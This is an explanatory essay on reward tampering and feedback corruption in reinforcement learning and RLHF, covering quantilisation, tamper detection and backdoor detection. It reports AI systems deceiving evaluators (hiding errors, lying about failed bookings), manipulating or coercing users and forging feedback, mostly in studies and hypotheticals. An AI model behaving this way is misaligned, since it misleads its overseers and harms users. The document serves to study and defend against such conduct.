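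Suppose a robot can be in the kitchen, the hall or the shower. The intended reward is 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the other two rooms. In the shower, a short circuit makes every reward reading 1. The robot knows that at most one room corrupts its readings, but not which one.

| Where the robot is | Reading for the kitchen | Reading for the hall | Reading for the shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
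| Hall | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary agent gets only each room's reading of itself, which is 1 for the kitchen, 0 for the hall and 1 for the shower. Either all three readings are right or one is wrong, which leaves four possibilities. The shower is worth 1 in three of them and 0 in the other. With decoupled feedback, the agent has three readings for each room, and at least two must be correct, so the majority is always right.

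Two rooms would sometimes be enough. If both gave the same reading, that reading would have to be right, because at most one room can give a wrong reading. If the readings differed, the robot couldn't tell which was right.

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the intended reward of every state in a finite expected time if it can get a reading of each state's reward from a safe state or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. Without a reading from a safe state, the agent needs readings from at least three states if one state may be corrupt, and from at least five if two may be. Once the agent can learn the rewards, its average regret can fall to zero.

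The paper applies this test to several ways of teaching an agent:

- In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state is the only observer of its own reward, so the test fails unless corruption is impossible.
- In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches what a person does and infers what they want. This mostly provides information about states that are a few steps away, which may not be enough observers. In one of the paper's examples, the agent always misperceives the person's action in one state and wrongly concludes that the person prefers to be there.
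- An agent that learns values from stories can hear about almost any situation from many different places, so it can plausibly have enough observers.
- In one form of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a person occasionally gives the agent a careful evaluation of some situation. If this happens in the laboratory, a single safe observer is enough.

A later training method, decoupled approval, applies the same idea to human approval of an agent's actions.

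The theorem assumes that corruption stays where it is, so it fits a fault in the shower better than deliberate tampering. A robot that tapes over its own lens carries the fault into every room. It would get false readings in the kitchen and the hall too, and a majority vote would confirm the error. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when an agent can influence the corruption, or when it receives false information about which state it is in. A vote also fails if the observers share a mistake, such as a bias in all the human evaluations.

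### Choosing at random among good options

An agent that can't get enough independent readings can still avoid relying on the single highest one. This is the idea behind quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. In the simplest version, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one of them at random and stays there.

Suppose there are 1,000 states and at most one is corrupt. The paper assumes that high rewards are common, meaning that for any threshold δ, at least a share 1 − δ of the states have an intended reward of δ or more. If δ is 0.968, at least 32 states qualify. An agent that picks among them at random has at most about a 3.2 per cent chance of picking the corrupt one, and each of the others has an intended reward of at least 0.968. The expected intended reward is therefore at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94, and the regret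 is at most about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, an ordinary agent can have a regret close to 1.

A higher threshold excludes poor states but leaves fewer good ones to dilute the corrupt state. For q corrupt states out of N, the best guarantee comes from δ = 1 − √(q/N), which gives

average regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

The guarantee weakens quickly as corruption becomes more common. The limit is 0.36 if one state in 25 is corrupt and 0.53 if one in ten is.

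Random choice helps because an agent that maximises its reward goes straight to the corrupt state if the reading there is the highest. But choosing actions at random isn't enough, because if 99 of 100 actions lead to the corrupt state and one leads to an uncorrupted state, the agent will nearly always end up in the corrupt one. A quantilising agent chooses at random between the two states, so it has an even chance of picking the uncorrupted one.

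Everitt and colleagues tested this on a simulated board of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but an intended reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had an intended reward of 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average intended reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Softmax Q-learning chooses actions at random but favors those with higher estimated values. The last row follows from choosing with equal probability between the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

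| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilisation, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilisation, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilisation, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Expected from an equal choice | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and had an observed reward of about 0.92 on every board. With two or four goal tiles, quantilisation did about as well as expected from an equal choice. With one goal tile, it did far worse than that at the two higher thresholds. The gap is too large to be explained by chance over 100 runs, and the paper gives no reason for it. That board has too few good tiles for the regret guarantee to apply.

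Individual runs also differ widely from these averages. A quantilising agent picks one state and stays there, so even with four goal tiles, about one agent in five would settle on the corrupt tile. The agent also has to visit every state before it chooses, which would be dangerous if some states do lasting damage.

Most robots can't do their job by staying in one place. For them, the paper defines a version that chooses among whole policies and requires those policies to get their reward from different states. Otherwise, the policies might all be different routes to the shower. Everitt and colleagues consider this version impractical because it needs too much data and computation, and its guarantee can be much weaker.

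They suggest that quantilisation may work well against deliberate tampering, because overriding a sensor may take a precise sequence of actions that few policies include. The argument is less convincing for a camera with an exposed lens, which a robot could cover in many ways. Designers also have to choose the threshold, and *MONA* (2025), a paper on another defence against reward hacking, lists the difficulty of assessing what is "good enough" as quantilisation's main shortcoming.

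### Detecting tampered measurements

Designers can also use several sensors and look for signs of interference. Interference is easiest to detect when the sensors disagree, but a capable agent may make them all show the same false result. Roger and colleagues call this measurement tampering, and in 2023 they published four datasets for testing ways to detect it.

One dataset consists of short Python programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault that contains a diamond. Three checks then test how shiny and how hard the contents are, and whether the printed list includes a diamond. In one example of tampering, the robber takes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness remains and the protector has rewritten the code behind the other two checks. As a result, all three checks indicate that the diamond is safe.

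The researchers first trained language models to predict the results of the checks. The detectors then had to determine from a model's internal activity whether a success was real, with reliable answers available only for a trusted set of simple cases without tampering.

One detection method uses failed tampering. If one check finds a diamond and another does not, something has probably interfered with them. The method trains a small classifier to recognise the model's internal activity in such cases, then applies it to cases in which all the checks agree, since successful tampering may produce similar activity.

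This method worked best on a dataset of stories about an AI that might deceive its auditors, though it was far from perfect. On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple baselines. The paper states in one passage that none of them came close to a detector trained on the correct answers, but in another that they almost matched it. On a dataset of programs that pass their tests but may be wrong, no method beat the simplest baseline. The examples were fixed in advance, so nothing was trying to evade the detectors.

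The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, has studied the same problem for systems that choose plans by predicting their results. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that if corrupting the sensors is easier than achieving the goal, developers may inadvertently build systems that corrupt them.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a post by a former ARC researcher, describes a proposed test for tampering that would remove different parts of an AI's plan and check whether the predicted camera images ever contradict each other. Suppose an AI guards a diamond watched by two cameras. Removing half of the actions from an honest plan may let a robber take the diamond, but both cameras will then show an empty vault. Doing the same to a tampering plan may leave one camera showing the diamond while the other shows that it has gone.

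The post raises several objections to the test. A plan with 20 actions has more than a million possible subsets, although an efficient search might not need to try them all. An AI could also hire people to tamper with the cameras, and then removing some of its own actions may never make the pictures contradict each other. An honest AI could fail the test if the robber is attacking the cameras, because removing some of its defences would leave one camera exposed. ARC has no solution to this problem, and the author knows of no concrete algorithm for the test.

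*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests whether a model's internal activity reveals that it is producing an answer in an unusual way. Two language models learned to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others. The detectors learned from correct answers to easy questions, then had to detect when the models followed the faulty rule on harder ones.

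The best detector ranked a random faulty case above a random normal one 94 per cent of the time for one model, but only 79 per cent for the other. It also had access to unlabelled examples of the faulty behaviour, which designers wouldn't have the first time a robot tampered with a sensor. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small changes to a model's parameters and measure how its error on each example rises and falls. If two outputs depend on the same mechanism, their errors tend to change together. An output is suspicious if its error does not change with those of the trusted examples.

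This method detected several kinds of backdoor (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) in language models. It ranked triggered cases above normal ones at least 98 per cent of the time, even when the model's internal activity had been disguised to defeat other detectors. Keenan and colleagues used backdoors because they are easy to create and reproduce. A planted trigger is a rather artificial substitute for a robot that has learned to cover a camera, and the method's success may not carry over to the robot.

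## Corrupting the feedback that trains a reward model

When developers train a reward model on human feedback, an agent can raise its reward by influencing the people who judge its work or altering the records of their judgements, without touching any code or sensor. Companies have used the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

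### How judgements become rewards

In a simple version of RLHF, a person compares two attempts at a task and picks the better one. The training algorithm assumes that people usually pick the attempt they value more, but make mistakes, mostly when the two are close. If G(a) is the total reward that attempt a deserves in the person's view, the chance that they prefer a to b is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[G(a) − G(b)])),

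where β measures how consistently the person picks the better attempt. The algorithm then looks for a reward model that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. As Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, explained, unlimited comparisons would determine every total up to an added constant, provided that people see everything that happened.

Suppose 1,000 residents of a city compare two budgets, and 600 prefer the one with more money for schools while 400 prefer the one with more for roads. With β = 1, the reward model scores schools higher by ln(600/400), or about 0.41. If the agent adds 1,000 forged votes for roads, the model scores roads higher by ln(1,400/600), or about 0.85. The agent now gets more reward for building roads, although nobody has altered the program that computes the reward. The forgery affects every later reward until honest votes outweigh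 it, and it would take 800 more votes for schools to bring the two budgets level.

### What people see, what they think and what gets recorded

An agent can interfere with feedback by affecting what the person sees, how the person judges it, or what ends up in the data.

In the best-known real case, researchers were training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched videos of its attempts. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts that the evaluators sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, and so gave positive feedback to the wrong behaviour. Everitt and Hutter called the evaluators' view misleading rather than corrupted, since the hand had not altered the video.

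An agent can also change the person's judgement. In one of Everitt and Hutter's hypothetical examples, an AI makes its supervisor falsely remember that it did something good and has not yet been rewarded. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a more ordinary case, in which a personal assistant gets its user hooked on addictive games. The user's wishes become easier to predict and satisfy, so the ratings go up. The user sees what the assistant does and sincerely approves of it.

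Corrupted feedback is hard to define because users can change their minds for good reasons as well as through manipulation. Kumar and colleagues compared the user's feedback with the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation. That standard works in a simulation, where the designer can write the preferences down. With a real user, somebody has to decide which influences count as manipulation.

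Everitt and Hutter's example of corrupted records is AIgov, a hypothetical system that runs a city's water, electricity, traffic and public funding. Residents tell it what they want through a web page. While trying out a better version of the page, AIgov discovers that it can submit unlimited preferences itself. It approves all its own actions, including this self-approval, and the residents' real preferences count for less and less.

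Accurate records can mislead a reward model too. Suppose a robot can make paper clips more easily than pencils, and it asks its supervisor a question worded so that almost anyone would answer "paper clips". The supervisor hears the question correctly, and the robot records the real answer. But the answer would have been the same whatever the supervisor wanted, so it is not evidence of a preference. A better reward model would account for the wording and give the answer no weight.

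Kumar and colleagues built a simulated world, REALab, to test whether agents learn to interfere with feedback. The agent had to collect apples, and the positions of movable blocks stored the feedback it received. Moving one kind of block temporarily falsified the feedback, while moving another kind shifted all later feedback, much as a lasting change in someone's preferences would.

An agent that learned from ordinary rewards ignored the apples and carried the blocks around. Another agent, which received advice on the value of each possible action, collected apples until it came close to a block, then picked up the block. An agent that learned by imitating demonstrations left the blocks alone. These results describe typical behaviour without saying how often it occurred, and pushing a block is much simpler than influencing a person. Still, the results show that the form of the feedback affects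 whether an agent learns to tamper with it.

### Direct and indirect incentives

Everitt and Hutter distinguished between direct and indirect incentives to corrupt feedback data. An agent has a direct incentive if it prefers a plan because the corrupted data will make the reward model wrongly give high rewards, and an indirect incentive if it prefers the plan for some other reason and the corruption is a by-product.

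We can tell the two incentives apart by imagining that the plan led to the same actions and observations but different feedback data. If the agent would then value the plan less, its incentive is at least partly direct. An agent can have both incentives at once.

An agent can have a direct incentive to corrupt the feedback even when the reward model penalises corruption. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and honest work earns 0.6 per step. An agent that feeds false data to the reward model earns nothing for the first 20 steps, then 1 per step once the data has changed how the model assigns reward. Over m steps, honest work earns 0.6m and corruption earns m − 20, so corruption earns more in any episode longer than 50 steps.

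Designers could make the reward model learn more slowly. If misleading it took 40 steps, corruption would benefit the agent only in episodes longer than 100 steps. But a slow reward model is slow to respond when people report a real problem. Designers could instead make the agent more short-sighted, but this would reduce its ability to plan.

The incentive to corrupt feedback can be indirect. Suppose AIgov saves money by cutting off one district's electricity every evening. The residents there can't get online to complain, so the only feedback comes from people who still have electricity. AIgov would have made the cuts even if the complaints had got through, but the reward model now learns that the cuts are popular and rewards more of them.

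Everitt and Hutter considered indirect corruption dangerous mainly when it reinforces itself. Otherwise, the agent will eventually switch to a plan that doesn't corrupt the data, and people can then correct the reward model.

The two incentives need different remedies. An agent that scores its plans with its current reward model has no direct incentive to corrupt its feedback, because misleading a later version of the model gains it nothing. This would not stop the power cuts, because AIgov chose them for their savings. In that case, the reward model needs feedback that the cuts can't suppress, such as decoupled feedback from people elsewhere who judge the policy.

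### Praise under threat

Another of Everitt and Hutter's hypothetical robots earns reward when its owner presses a button on a remote control. The remote works only with the owner's fingerprint and sends the rating over an encrypted channel. The robot seizes the owner's vinyl records and threatens to break one each time it gets less than the maximum reward. It also breaks records if anyone comes too close or if its charging socket loses power.

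An agent can threaten its owner into giving it the highest rating, even though the owner sees what is happening and hates it. A fingerprint lock and encryption guarantee only that the rating came from the owner. Everitt and Hutter treated this vulnerability to threats as a fault in using a person as a reward function, since people under threat will give a high reward in a situation they consider bad. The rating also counts as corrupted by Kumar and colleagues' standard, because the reported preference differs from the one the owner would have had without the threat.

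A reward model could prolong the damage. It would learn from the coerced rating that the owner likes what the robot did, and it might keep rewarding threats after the owner recovered the records.

### Judging work from a partial view

The robot hand fooled people who could see only part of what happened. Lang and colleagues studied this situation mathematically. In their model, an evaluator sees part of an agent's work, forms a belief about the rest and rates the work by its expected value under that belief. RLHF then trains the agent to do whatever looks best to the evaluator.

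One example is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. If the log has no message about the installation, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, a failure with visible errors −2, a hidden failure −4 and a skipped installation 0, and half of all attempts succeed. When the evaluator sees no message, it believes there is a 25 per cent chance that the agent hid a failure, so it assigns the outcome an expected value of 0.25 × −4 = −1.

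| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows any errors | 4 | 4 |
| Installs and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1 |

Training on this evaluator's feedback teaches the agent to hide errors. With these values, showing errors looks better only to an evaluator who thinks that silence means a hidden failure more than half the time.

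An evaluator who is too suspicious instead teaches the agent to produce output that the evaluator would rather not read. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the evaluator assumes from this that the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to produce a long log.

Lang and colleagues called hiding the errors deceptive inflation and producing the unwanted log overjustification. They proved that RLHF leads to at least one of these whenever the policy that looks best is not the best and the best policy does not look best. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. For any policy,

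apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate.

The policy that looks best to the evaluator has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy, but a lower true value. The gap between its apparent and true value is therefore larger, so the evaluator must overestimate it more, which is called deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is called overjustification. Neither requires the agent to intend to deceive anyone.

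The theorem does not show how often this happens in practice. It also assumes unlimited comparisons and a training algorithm that finds the policy with the highest learned reward.

Lang and Forré extend the theory by asking what a reward model could learn if it accounted for the evaluator's beliefs. In the robot hand example, it would treat the positive feedback as approval of grasping the ball, which is what the evaluators thought they saw. However, it is difficult to find out what evaluators believe. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to represent those beliefs but have not tested the idea.

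### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes a language model's mistakes harder for people to spot. One task was to answer a two-choice question about a long passage and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a program. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they imitated a hurried evaluator by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

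The researchers then recruited 35 people to check the answers and 10 students to check the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
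|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more accurate after RLHF, but people approved of them more often. The models' invented evidence became more convincing and their arguments more consistent. Some wrong programs were harder to read and passed every test the evaluators wrote.

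Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that this was ordinary RLHF. They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the reading examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems. The reward models did not see the reading passages at all, so they could reward a persuasive argument but had little information for checking whether it was right.

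Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. When they used the new model with the shortened passages, accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose.

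Wen and colleagues told the critics that the limited information was deliberate, since real evaluators also have limited information. Their paper did not mention it. Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

The original human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models. They are weak evidence that RLHF usually has this effect, because the reading models had little chance of earning reward by answering correctly. The experiment is better evidence of what happens when neither the agent nor its reward model can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

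### Training on users' approval

A chatbot's users can also supply feedback, for example by clicking a thumbs-up button. This is cheaper than paying evaluators, but the chatbot may have a lot of information about the person who will rate it.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models. They chose four settings in which users might reward bad behaviour.

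| Setting | Why the user might reward bad behaviour | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a trip | The user can't see that the booking tool failed | Claim that the booking succeeded |
| Advice about a risky action | Users who take the risk enjoy it at first and rate the chatbot higher | Leave out the dangers |
| Therapy-like conversation | The user wants support for a harmful plan | Encourage the plan |
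| Political questions | The user likes agreement | Agree with extreme views |

The booking chatbot took advantage of what users couldn't see. The advice chatbot changed what users did, and so how they felt when they rated it, although the researchers considered that set-up unrealistic. In the other two settings, the chatbot mostly learned to satisfy wishes users already had.

The researchers then made only some users in the therapy setting susceptible. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving other users appropriate advice. Paid evaluators are harder to target this way because the model usually knows nothing about them.

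Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but the booking chatbot went from lying about failed bookings to talking users out of booking.

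The main weakness of the study is that real people may not behave like simulated users. Two cases from 2025 involved real users. After an update in April, OpenAI's model GPT-4o flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

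Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' response. The user trial was of little use against flattery because it relied on the same kind of approval as the training. The case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, since OpenAI changed several things at once.

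In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta measured the effect of one such reward more directly. They trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart, which happens for only about 0.1 per cent of messages. They then trained versions of a chatbot on this reward along with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on real users.

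Users gave 9.7 per cent more hearts to a chatbot trained with a small weight on hearts than to a version trained without that reward. Tripling the weight raised the increase to 28 per cent, but the chatbot's helpfulness score fell further. The reward model also sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal.

People often react with a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. When training put too much emphasis on hearts, Meta's chatbot began adding farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to its messages. This was gaming, since the chatbot exploited a pattern in the reward model without changing the model's training data. But if Meta trained its next reward model on users' reactions to this chatbot, the data would include any hearts the farewells attracted, and the new model could reward farewells even more.

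## Learning a reward without giving the agent a reason to corrupt it

An agent that learns from human feedback needs some connection to the people who provide it, so designers can't protect the feedback by isolating the agent from them. But designers can change what the agent gains by corrupting the feedback. Some methods do this by changing how a planning agent uses its reward model, and others by changing which actions the training algorithm reinforces.

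### Three ways to score a plan

A planning agent predicts what each plan would lead to, including the feedback people would give along the way. Everitt and Hutter distinguish three ways to use this prediction. Let h be the full sequence of actions and observations under a plan, D the feedback received so far, and F the further feedback the plan would produce. M(h | D) is the score the reward model gives h after training on D.

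- The stationary reward uses only the feedback already received: M(h | D).
- The dynamic reward adds the predicted feedback: M(h | D, F).
- The counterfactual reward replaces the real feedback with the feedback D′ that a fixed default policy would have produced: Σ P(D′ | default policy) × M(h | D′), where the sum runs over every possible D′.

In all three cases the agent uses its current method of learning from feedback, as in current-function optimisation, so it gains nothing by overwriting the reward signal.

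Suppose AIgov, the hypothetical system that runs a city, can repair a swimming pool or close it. Its reward model scores each plan by the residents' average rating, which is 0.6 for repairing the pool and 0.7 for closing it. AIgov predicts that the rating for closing it will fall to 0.2 next month, when the residents read a report on the effects. It could also forge enough ratings to raise the score for closing the pool to 1. The default policy leaves the ratings alone.

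| Reward | Repair | Close | Close and forge ratings | What AIgov does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Closes the pool, with no reason to forge |
| Dynamic | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | Closes the pool and forges ratings |
| Counterfactual | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Repairs the pool |

The stationary reward is the current reward model's score, so it removes the direct incentive to corrupt feedback. But the agent also ignores corrections it can predict. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that works out that people disapprove of stealing before its reward model has learned this. The agent steals anyway, until someone notices and corrects the model.

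The stationary reward also makes the agent time-inconsistent (TI), because each new batch of feedback changes its reward model. A TI-considering agent might prevent these changes by incapacitating the people who give the feedback, so Everitt and Hutter recommend the stationary reward only for TI-ignoring agents. These agents have no incentive to learn more about what people want.

An agent with a stationary reward can also get stuck after an accident. Suppose an action happens to insert a false record that gives the maximum reward for repeating the action. Once the agent has tried it, the reward model assigns a high reward to doing it again, and each repetition adds another false record. Decoupled feedback can help by giving the action a low score before the agent tries it, but a more destructive action might overwrite that feedback too.

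With a dynamic reward, the agent takes future corrections into account and has no reason to prevent them. But it also has a direct incentive to corrupt the feedback, as in the forged ratings example. Model-free agents, which learn from the rewards they actually receive, come closest to this design, so developers may end up with it by default.

One remedy is to allow a plan only if the agent predicts that, on average, it will leave the reward model's estimates unchanged. Gathering evidence passes this test if the agent can't predict which way the evidence will shift the estimates. Forging ratings fails because the agent knows exactly how they will change the estimates. But the test may also reject every honest plan, as it would in the swimming-pool example, where AIgov can already predict that the residents will change their minds. Comparing the estimates predicted under each plan with those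 predicted under the default policy, instead of with the current estimates, reduces this problem.

The counterfactual reward combines the advantages of the other two, but the agent has to simulate a second course of events and train the reward model on the results, in principle at every step. The agent also can't ask a particular question and learn from the answer, because the reward model is trained only on the feedback that the default policy would have produced. Everitt and Hutter suggest a default policy that seeks knowledge or acts at random, so that the hypothetical feedback covers enough situations.

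### Treating the intended reward as unknown

In direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward itself, although it doesn't know what that is. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that chooses the plan with the highest expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θ⋆) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θ⋆) + … + R(Sₘ; Θ⋆).

Here Θ⋆, the intended settings of the reward function, is a hidden quantity. The agent starts with a probability for each possible Θ⋆ and updates it by Bayes' rule as feedback D comes in:

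P(Θ⋆ | D) ∝ P(Θ⋆) × P(D | Θ⋆, states, actions).

The last factor is a model of the user. It gives the probability of the feedback for each thing the user might want.

The agent can't change Θ⋆, and feedback affects its expected reward only by helping it choose later actions. So the only instrumental goal the agent can have for the feedback is to make it more informative. Much as with current-function agents, this assumes that the feedback doesn't directly affect the world or the reward, and that it carries information only about Θ⋆.

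The rocks-and-diamonds board on which a user can correct the reward function shows the effect. The board has one diamond and two rocks. Suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want diamonds and no rocks, or rocks and no diamonds.

| What the agent does | Reward per step if the user wants diamonds | Reward per step if the user wants rocks | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes in the diamond | 1 | −1 | 0 |
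| Pushes in both rocks | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Visits the user, then does what the user wants | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

Everitt and colleagues conclude that, if enough time remains, an agent that knows it can trust the user's update will visit the user as soon as possible and then collect diamonds. A TI-ignoring agent reached the user only because the tile was on its route, but a direct learner would make a detour to get there. The direct learner gains nothing by stepping on a parameter tile, because it knows that its own step is not evidence of what the user wants.

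To build a direct learner, a developer has to program the agent to include in each simulated future what it would learn along the way. An easy mistake is to have the agent form a best guess about Θ⋆ from the feedback so far and score every plan by that guess. This produces a TI-ignoring agent, which sees no benefit in the visit.

### When the model of the user is wrong

The agent never observes Θ⋆, so it can't learn from experience how feedback depends on Θ⋆. The designers have to supply the model of the user, and the agent's conclusions are very sensitive to that model.

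Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that the user wants rocks, and the user corrects it, saying they want diamonds. If the agent's designers assumed that users' corrections are right 99 per cent of the time, the probability of diamonds rises from 10 to about 92 per cent. If they assumed 60 per cent, it rises only to about 14 per cent, and the agent goes on collecting rocks. The agent then ignores a good correction because its designers underestimated the user, although ignoring the correction would be sensible if it were a mistake.

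Models of user feedback commonly assume that users act more or less rationally in pursuit of what they want. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't hold for feedback the agent has corrupted, which need not resemble any feedback a rational user would give. An agent with such a model may draw false conclusions from corrupted feedback even if it had no incentive to cause the corruption.

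The incentive to corrupt feedback returns if the agent plans with different probabilities from those it learns with. A Bayesian agent can't expect to move its own beliefs in a chosen direction. But if a separate reward model treats all feedback as genuine, a planner that can forge feedback can predict how the forgery will change the score. Everitt and Hutter consider this the main practical drawback of direct learning, because developers usually build systems from separate parts, and full Bayesian reasoning often requires too much computation.

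An agent that wants information can do harm even if it has a perfect model of the user. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user. On the board above, knowing what the user wants is worth 1.5 per step, whether the agent finds out by asking politely or by making threats. The agent would hold back if it already believed that the user minds being threatened more than the answer is worth, but it may not have learned that yet. A theorem by Stuart Armstrong and others shows that agents of this kind won't deliberately influence which reward function they infer, but they could still use bad methods to infer it sooner.

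With the counterfactual approach, the designers don't need to supply a model of the user, as long as the agent can learn how the user's updates work and they work the same way under the default policy. Suppose the default policy on the same board is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has explored the board can predict that this would have set the reward function to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds whether or not it visits the user. Stepping on a parameter tile would change the actual reward function but not the hypothetical one, so the agent has no reason to do it.

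The result depends on the default policy. If that policy stood still at the starting position, the user would never have corrected the reward function, and the agent would collect rocks. It would keep collecting them even after a real correction, because that correction would not have happened under the default policy.

Everitt and colleagues suggest safeguarding both approaches by making the agent TI-ignoring about changes to its learning method. If the learning goes wrong, the users can replace the method with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent will have no reason to resist.

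### Treating the reward signal as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) applies similar reasoning to an ordinary reward signal. The agent takes one action, which leads to a state s, and receives one reward r. It assigns a probability C(u) to each utility function u that might be the true one. It treats the reward as evidence and rules out every function for which u(s) differs from r.

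On its own, this doesn't help, because the agent takes whatever reward it receives as the exact value of the state. It therefore still does best by setting its own reward to the maximum.

In one example, a chess agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 in either case. If the agent loses on purpose and fixes its reward sensor at 1, the reading rules out the first possibility. The agent has in effect manufactured evidence for a goal that is easier to reach, so it now values the loss at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position.

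The remedy is a constraint on actions. The agent may take an action only if, in every state that might result, the rewards it expects to observe have the same probabilities as the rewards implied by its beliefs about the utility function. After a loss with a working sensor, the agent expects −1 with probability two-thirds and 1 with probability one-third, which matches its beliefs. With the sensor fixed at 1, it expects 1 for certain, so the constraint rules the action out. Losing is now worth

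2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3,

and the agent prefers the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter prove that under this constraint the value of any action a becomes

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × C(u) × u(s),

summed over states and utility functions. The reward signal has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying it. It can still learn from the reward that arrives. Deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change anyone's belief about whether there is milk in it, but seeing the milk should.

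The designers don't have to list the actions that count as tampering, but they do need to give the agent initial beliefs that agree with its reward predictions whenever the sensor is working. In a simulation with 20 states and 10 possible utility functions, knowing that the sensor worked in two of the states was enough to work out these beliefs. An ordinary agent always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at the maximum reward. Under most settings, the constrained agent was permitted to choose only states with a working sensor.

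The constraint doesn't catch every fault. In the neutral chess position, a sensor stuck at 0 satisfies it because the agent expects 0 anyway. The proof covers only a single action and a single reward. Everitt and Hutter left open what happens over longer sequences and what happens when the two sets of probabilities agree only approximately.

### Asking about one action while taking another

These methods require an agent that reasons explicitly about probabilities, which is difficult to build with neural networks. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method that needs only a small change to ordinary training algorithms.

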